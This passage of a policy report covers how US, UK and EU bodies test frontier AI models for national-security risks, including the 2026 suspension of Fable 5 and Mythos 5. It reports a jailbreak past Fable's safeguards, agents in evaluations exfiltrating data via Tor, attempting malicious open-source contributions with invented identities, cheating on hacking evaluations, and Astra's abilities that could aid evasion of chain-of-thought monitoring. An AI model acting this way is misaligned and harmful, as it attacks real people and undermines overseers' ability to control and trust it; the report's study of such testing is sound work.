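Which version they test matters even more. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass hacking questions to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Fable made no progress on offensive tasks in Anthropic's own tests, which did not try to bypass the classifiers. Anthropic says Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, had the strongest hacking ability of any model. Fable could therefore fall outside the order if testers used the public product,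 but rank first on the same benchmark if they used the underlying model. The order's public text refers only to "AI models", so the testers choose which version to use.

The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order's phrase "Such a determination" could mean the threshold or the verdict on each model, and DiMolfetta reads it as including the verdicts. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn its result. It also can't use the order to challenge the result in court, because under a standard clause the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

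A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect its trade secrets and guard against insider threats. Those partners may get the model well before the public does, and the order sets no length for the period between the two releases.

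An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Anthropic's timetable for Claude Mythos Preview supports his claim. The company released the model to selected partners six weeks after first using it internally, and a 90-day review would have more than doubled that time.

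The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. In the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate". Ropes & Gray expects the choice of partners to have commercial effects, since some companies would get the most capable models before their competitors.

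The administration's description of the scheme as voluntary rests on the final clause of section 3, under which nobody may read the section as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only section 3. Officials keep whatever powers other laws give them, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

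### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after releasing the two models, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company told customers that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The company responded by switching the models off for everyone.

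Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, uses such letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published this one on 16 June. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations also allow it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

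Neither ground fitted well. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked the power to regulate it. The military-intelligence rule covers a list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country.

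For foreigners inside the United States, the department would have to argue that each use was a "deemed export", meaning the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that a Fable user sees only the model's replies, not its weights or code. The government could answer that a rival can train its own model on enough replies (the "distillation" that NSPM-11 was meant to prevent). The essay responds that the same regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's legal authority.

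Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger. Anthropic learned from officials that the concern was a jailbreak, and later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same problems, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no ability beyond what other models already offered. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison because the other models were sold publicly.

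Anthropic also argued that the researchers had only reached what it calls the safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still hasn't reached anything dangerous. A government tester may count a request that gets through as a failed safeguard, while the company considers the margin to have worked as intended. The industry had no agreed scale for settling such disagreements. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

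The government's account came mainly from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, at a July House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still leave a risk that officials won't accept. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that no such review was required.

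The NSA's benchmark was not due until August, and Kessler credited the assessment to Commerce, so the government apparently intervened without using the procedure that Trump had just ordered. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) calls the intervention the government's most significant to date in an AI company's operations.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, compared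 with about 200 firms that had been using Mythos earlier in the month. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for their tests. Lutnick wrote on X that the outcome was the result of working with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), although the government had ruled out preclearance four weeks earlier.

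OpenAI had received no such order, but it also changed its plans after a request from the administration, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Mayer Brown quotes a developer, evidently OpenAI, calling this a "short-term step" towards a repeatable process. Axios reports that the company considered the government's reviews unsustainable. The full public release followed in July.

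### The NSA loses its own access

The suspension also cut off part of the NSA, which Trump had just chosen to judge such models. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. Lutnick's restriction applied only to foreigners, but the analysts, who are American citizens, lost access because Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone.

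The NSA used Anthropic's Mythos models partly to attack its own networks in controlled exercises. Its red teams got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to the models. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, caused alarm by reporting that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described Mythos breaking into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. Even by the official's account, the NSA was learning about the model by using it on real systems rather than on a benchmark that imitates them.

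In August, DiMolfetta cited New York Times reporting that the NSA was also experimenting with Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that wants a model for spying has a reason to get it early and to keep its developer cooperative. The agency judging whether a model is dangerous may therefore also want it to be good at hacking, though this doesn't make the NSA's scores wrong.

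The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos anyway.

### The framework since August

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and shared its terms only with the companies taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reports that officials explained the framework to industry at invitation-only staff-level meetings, which employees of the chipmaker Nvidia attended. It was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether a foreign government could be one.

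The White House told major developers that month that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. This is a surprising gap, because testing before release is most useful for these models. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The NSA can test an open-weight model after publication without asking permission, but by then attackers can download it too.

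On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models". He would not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased system. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model on a company's servers, running a copy inside a government network or testing it for weaknesses. It was not clear from Kosiba's remarks whether the pre-release programme was fully running.

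Under NSPM-11, the NSA also helps write the standard test methods, which were due by 3 October, and works with companies through its AI Security Center to protect data centres and advanced models. The Congressional Research Service expects this work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. The memorandum tells officials to make the best models widely available to national security staff, so the NSA uses companies' models as well as testing and helping to protect them. The researchers also warn that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would give attackers a new target. The June order relies on existing budgets and does not specify what resources the benchmarking will need.

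On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bessent already shared responsibility for the framework under the June order. Clayton had no named role in section 3, but as director he oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

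VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton for the body, which the article calls a task force (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Axios, 6 December 2026). The article's main claim is that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and mostly approves of it.

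The claim is plausible but poorly supported. VandeHei doesn't name a rejected model, give a date, cite a legal power or attribute the statement to a particular source. "Several" may include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, all of which were public knowledge by July. It's unclear what "rejected" means, because the NSA has no veto under the order. A company may have agreed to officials' request to wait, or officials may have threatened another export-control letter. The article also doesn't establish that a model's score on the secret benchmark led to any refusal.

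According to VandeHei, the administration asked leading developers to stop research that might help break encryption, and it is unclear whether all of them did. A day later, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on such research. Those restrictions would go well beyond testing finished models.

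### Whether a company can refuse

Developers can formally ignore the procedure, because the order contains no penalty for staying out. Trump also shortened the review so that it wouldn't slow companies down. Some developers want to take part. Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years before the suspension, and it believes officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. There is also a good security argument for early access. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) that intelligence agencies need to see models that could be used for hacking and cyberdefence, though he also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role.

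Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that a company can decline to hand over a model but "can't decline the label" the NSA gives it. The label has no legal consequences under the order, but Kessler suggested in July that officials might act on it. When Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government had any authority to make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignore the order's pathway, and that companies now know this. Because Kessler attached a consequence to skipping the procedure, it is no longer voluntary in the ordinary sense.

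The seriousness of the threat depends partly on the courts. The June letter stretched export law so far that a judge might well reject the next one if a company sued. But lawsuits can take months or years, and by the end of one the model may no longer be at the frontier. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied the same day and negotiated. Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the public share sale the company was preparing. Officials had reportedly asked the company to pull Fable voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. That request probably came before the letter, which would mean the government issued the order after the request failed.

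Members of Congress have objected to the method as much as the result. Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter to Lutnick on 18 June that called the licence requirement a significant new application of export control powers. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expects more rules on the release of frontier models, but doesn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". The government may also have become less open about its tests, since a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) refers to reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

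The critics' argument is stronger for the few American companies that sell access to closed frontier models. In June, OpenAI let the government approve its first customers even though no order required it to, and Anthropic had promised more access than before by the time the suspension ended. The law firm Ropes & Gray had predicted that a voluntary scheme might become an expected standard once enough companies joined. Foreign companies are freer to stay out, and the firm expects some to hesitate to give their models to an American spy agency.

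A formal licensing law would restrict these companies more, but it would also give them protections they now lack. An agency that refuses a licence normally has to give reasons, which the applicant can challenge in court. If the administration did reject several models, as VandeHei reports, it may have done so without giving their developers reasons or a way to challenge the decision in court.

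## The Commerce Department's testing centre and its interagency task force

The Commerce Department holds the government's main testing agreements with AI developers, although it runs no weapons laboratory or intelligence agency. Its testing centre, a civilian office within NIST, uses the agreements to get access to models. The centre's staff run tests that don't require classified information, and an interagency task force brings in people who can run those that do. In principle, a company can negotiate once with the centre instead of dealing separately with the NSA, the NNSA and others.

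### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the centre in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the main public summary of the terms. The centre had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson who called them "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually state both sides' intentions without binding them as a contract would, so a company could probably leave without penalty.

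Under the agreements, government evaluators can test a model before and after its public release. Early tests give the developer a chance to fix problems before release, and later ones show how the released model handles jailbreaks that users have since invented. According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Presumably, then, some results show what a model can do, and others show only what its safeguards let through.

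The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". NIST's wording could describe an option that evaluators rarely use, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* treats classified testing of the three companies' models as certain. Even as an option it saves time, because the developer has already accepted classified testing in principle when a weapons laboratory asks to see a model. The two sides still have to agree on the practical terms.

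The announcement does not give the centre power to delay a release. NIST's stated aims are to inform the government and to encourage "voluntary product improvements". But Lutnick said in 2025 that the centre would regularly work with other parts of the department, including BIS, the export-control bureau. A year later BIS sent the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, and the bureau's head credited CAISI with the analysis. A developer that hands over a model without safeguards is therefore giving evidence to a department that can act against it, which could make companies more guarded about what they share.

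The public record of the agreements may have shrunk since May. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked Lutnick, among other things, about reports that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The centre borrows most of its secret expertise through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The AI Safety Institute announced the group on 20 November 2024, with itself as chair, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Each member was to lend its expertise, technical infrastructure and resources. NIST did not publicly assign subjects to them, but their ordinary work suggests who does what:

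- The Defense Department joined with the NSA, which knows hacking, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the armed forces adopt AI.
- The Energy Department brought ten of its 17 national laboratories, with their nuclear scientists, supercomputers and secure facilities. Only three of the 17 are weapons laboratories, so at least seven of the ten mainly do other work. NIST didn't name them.
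- The Department of Homeland Security joined with CISA, which knows how an attack on a power grid or water utility might unfold.
- The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, can judge answers about viruses and toxins.

By May 2026, the task force had participants from more than 10 agencies. Its growth is hard to measure because the 2024 list mixed whole departments with agencies inside them, and NIST did not name the new participants in its updated announcement.

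The task force, which the centre chairs, covers subjects that include nuclear and radiological security and conventional military capabilities. The centre's own mandate names neither of these among its risks. Members jointly develop new test methods and assess risks, and they run red-teaming exercises.

### How an evaluation passes between agencies

An evaluation starts when a developer gives CAISI a model. The centre's staff can run unclassified tests, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. If the questions are classified, people with the right clearances must do the work in a secure facility. Evaluators regularly send feedback through the task force.

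If a new model did unusually well on published questions about enriching uranium, the centre's staff could report the score, but they would have to ask an Energy Department laboratory whether the model's longer answers would help a weapons programme. The laboratory's experts could question the model in a secure facility and say whether its answers were worrying, perhaps without explaining why. Even if the centre's staff have clearances, the need-to-know rule may keep the details from them.

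A civilian chair can therefore make sure that qualified people run the classified tests, but may have no way to check how they were scored. If the NSA and the centre disagreed about a model's hacking ability, the centre might not be able to see the NSA's evidence. NIST's announcements don't cover who would settle such a disagreement, or who combines the agencies' findings into one judgement on the model.

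The task force was also set up to carry out Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which Trump cancelled in June 2026. That month, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised a Wall Street Journal report and described CAISI as likely to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

### What the centre has tested

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that developers had not yet released. That is more than one a month since the first agreements. The count appears to include tests before and after release, and NIST didn't break it down by subject, developer or level of secrecy. It is good evidence that the centre gets regular access to models, but it shows little about how thorough the tests are, since an evaluation might be anything from an overnight run of automated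 questions to weeks of work by experts.

Much of the centre's published security work covers Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without anyone's agreement. It evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025 and again in April 2026. Senator Budd's office says the centre found significant security vulnerabilities in them. The centre has since assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Officials had reportedly told the centre that month to stop publishing. Information about its tests of American models often comes only from the developers, as with Anthropic's statement that CAISI had tested the safeguards on Fable 5.

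The best documented test is in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that the data and testing company Scale AI developed with the centre under a February 2025 agreement. The government chose the subject, experts wrote questions on designing and making molecules and on managing chemical information, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous because a method for making a useful substance may also work for a harmful one.

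Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the best models' lead is real. The results on refusals were more worrying. Models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and models usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

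The researchers also wanted to learn how much a novice would gain from a model. A question set can show this only indirectly, because a correct answer doesn't help a novice who can't carry it out in a laboratory. A human uplift study would measure the gain better, but it costs more and is harder to repeat for 30 models.

Scale kept the questions out of circulation so that models couldn't learn them in training. A company can do this by contract, without security classification. That works for chemistry questions that a specialist could write from open knowledge, but it would not work for a test based on secret intelligence about a particular group's weapons programme. A company employee who leaked questions protected only by contract would generally face a lawsuit, not prosecution for disclosing state secrets.

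The centre has published least on biology. Its mandate covers biosecurity, and the National Institutes of Health is on the task force, but neither of NIST's announcements includes a biological result.

### Who decides which tests are classified

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick announced that the centre would be called CAISI and that its mandate would include "unclassified evaluations" (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The centre was instructed the same day to coordinate with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies.

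Biden's memorandum had already set out the division of labour before the phrase appeared. Lutnick mostly changed the purpose. He complained that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security", and he told the centre to compare American AI with that of adversaries and look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems.

The centre took its present name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By 28 October FedScoop was calling the centre "recently renamed". Its web page lists almost exactly the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term had no legal definition when Trump signed the order, which gave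 the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one.

The centre's mandate to lead unclassified tests doesn't bar it from helping with classified ones, but it leaves others to lead those. No single official decides which tests are classified. The Atomic Energy Act largely determines this for nuclear weapons, and Trump did so for hacking when he ordered a classified benchmark in June 2026.

It is less clear whether tests in chemistry and biology would be classified. Trump cancelled the planned pilot project for classified tests in both subjects along with Biden's memorandum, and the June order's benchmark covers only hacking. An authorised official would decide under the general secrecy order of 2009. The centre can presumably run an open chemistry test as long as it relies on open knowledge, but could no longer do so if, for example, an intelligence agency supplied secret material for the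 questions.

### The dispute over who should lead

The NSA's lead role on hacking followed a fight inside the administration. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku described Commerce officials and national security aides as sharply split in May 2026 over who should evaluate AI models (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). One person they interviewed called it a "knife fight". An earlier draft order would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to submit reports, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Silicon Valley's allies in the administration lobbied against the draft because they thought it was too close to Biden's approach.

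The order Trump signed gave the centre no such mandate. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the centre continue its work alongside the agency.

In May the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, called the centre "the right institutional home" for evaluating AI, and OpenAI wanted the government to strengthen it. Companies have an obvious reason to want a civilian agency with no power over releases, rather than a spy agency, to test their models. A civilian lead also has a practical advantage, since foreign customers may worry less about a model that a measurement agency has examined. The NSA's advantage is its secret knowledge of software flaws, which matters most for the hardest hacking tests.

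The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that the Defense Department bring in outside research centres that already work for it and have secure facilities. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models, and leave the secret testing to others.

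### Staff, money and leadership

NIST's web page for the centre does not list its staff size or budget. The centre's partnerships suggest that it relies heavily on outside help. Scale built its chemistry benchmark, and it has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit group. The centre also does work that has little to do with weapons, such as helping the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies buy. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the job requires, and proposes a new laboratory under the Commerce Department, to which the centre would contribute a base of expertise.

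The centre had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a researcher who had recently worked at Anthropic, held the post for four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). That experience was useful because he needed to borrow the department's scientists. Fall announced the May agreements and resigned on 20 July, after three months in the post.

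Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason for the resignation, though Khanna's questions cite reports that the White House forced Fall out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Fall left 12 days before the deadline for the NSA's benchmark and the voluntary framework. The Commerce Department was already due to advise on both through Raman, who now also had to run the centre. In mid-August Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick that the centre still had no permanent director.

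## Secret and public testing in Britain and other countries

Britain has put most of its AI testing into one civilian body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Some AISI staff hold the country's highest security clearances, but the institute publishes far more about its tests than the NSA or the NNSA. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, and grew out of an earlier government taskforce at the time of the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023. Like the Commerce Department's centre in Washington, it needs developers' agreement to test models it cannot download.

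### Subjects and partners

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people as the institute's subjects, but not nuclear weapons. According to the factsheet, the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and "defence science agencies". The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, so the institute can consult people who know about secret software flaws, though it isn't part of an intelligence agency itself. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has long worked on chemical and biological weapons. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs British warheads, would be the obvious body to assess a model's answers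 on nuclear weapon design, but the factsheet doesn't mention it.

In October 2024, AISI argued that state testers can build national security information into their tests in a way that other evaluators can't. To do that, some of their staff must be allowed to see the information.

### Which staff are cleared

Everyone at the institute must pass a criminal record check and basic personnel checks. The institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, which according to the Institute for Government includes a search of MI5's records. Other requirements vary by job.

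AISI's chemical and biological team has the strictest hiring requirements. Its *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, makes every appointment conditional on Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires for regular, unsupervised access to top secret material. A *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* job was advertised as open only to British nationals and requiring the next clearance down, with Developed Vetting as a possibility. The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality for its other teams, so it recruits for chemical and biological work from a much smaller pool.

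The American centre may have to accept another agency's verdict on a model's answer without being told the reasons. At the British institute, staff who run a test can at least be cleared to read the threat intelligence behind it, subject to the need-to-know rule.

### What the institute publishes and what it keeps back

The institute publishes scores for named American models, while the NSA's classified benchmark will not produce public results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, found the model a step up on earlier ones. Its next big test was of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that on the hardest of four levels of hacking task, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. The older GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time.

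AISI also gives away much of its software, including its testing platform, Inspect, and publishes problems with its own methods. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Developers and outside researchers can use that finding to check their own tests.

AISI said in a 2024 statement of its approach to evaluations that it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game them, and that it would publish only a selection of results, leaving out proprietary and national security information. Its chemical and biological team sends findings directly to AI companies, British officials and allied governments, and the public gets a less detailed version. AISI's first trends report, from December 2025, used a sample of the institute's full set of tasks to compare models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols.

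AISI publishes some results late. Its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models used internal hacking tests from 2025. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### The July incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test that went wrong. Staff were comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into. They ran seven models through the ranges 122 times in total, turning off the developers' misuse filters and allowing internet access so that the models would have the tools a human attacker has.

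On 28 July the security team noticed data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, and had invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, which were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

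The test itself was part of the cause. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone, and no system monitored the runs as they happened. But some agents behaved this way even when the task was set up correctly.

A classified facility with no open internet connection would have contained the agent, but testers there would have missed the behaviour unless they had built a convincing imitation of the internet inside. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and rebuilt its controls with help from the NCSC. It could not resume most testing until the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking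 ability.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra

The institute still tested Astra before its release on 3 September, using different methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results. One evaluation tested whether Astra would take actions outside its task. The testers gave it difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment, where other language models generated the result of every command and Astra could not reach any real system.

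It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%), attacking the suppliers of open-source software much as Mythos 5 had in July. It wrote malicious contributions, invented identities and made legitimate contributions first to build trust. When the testers used one clear sentence in the instructions to rule out internet use more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500, a drop too large to be chance. Two failures in 500 would still be a lot for a model that millions of people use.

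Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. The institute couldn't yet tell whether that was why, and was running further experiments. It published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release, and reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

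A second set of tests measured how easily people could supervise the model by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Without writing anything out, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take people about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its chain of thought 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so. It also warned that it had had little time for testing and that the maths result might be inflated if similar problems had appeared in training.

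None of this needed secret information, and publishing it helps attackers very little. The institute was measuring how the model behaves, and knowing that Astra sometimes invents identities doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The case for secrecy is much stronger for tests of what a model knows about toxins, and the institute publishes less about those.

### Access without legal power

The institute promises "pre-release access to multiple frontier models" in its job advertisements, but companies can withdraw that access at any time. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute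 with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but points out that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and can't compel them to share anything.

The government announced new AI security plans in October, including changes to legislation (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't asked for compulsory powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it said it did not want to "mandate requirements" and offered to help companies agree on good practice. That is a sensible position for a body that depends on the companies' cooperation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, calls it a delicate path as demands for regulation grow.

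### The European Union

The European Union, unlike Britain, can legally require developers to give it access to their models, but it has little classified information. Its AI Act of 2024 put general-purpose models under the supervision of the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk. It can then request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

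The EU AI Act leaves national security to the member states, as the EU's treaties require. The treaties also let a member state withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The AI Office could therefore require OpenAI to give it access to a model, but it couldn't require a French weapons designer to assess the model's answers. France is the only EU country with nuclear weapons, and in 2025 it placed its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, under the prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry.

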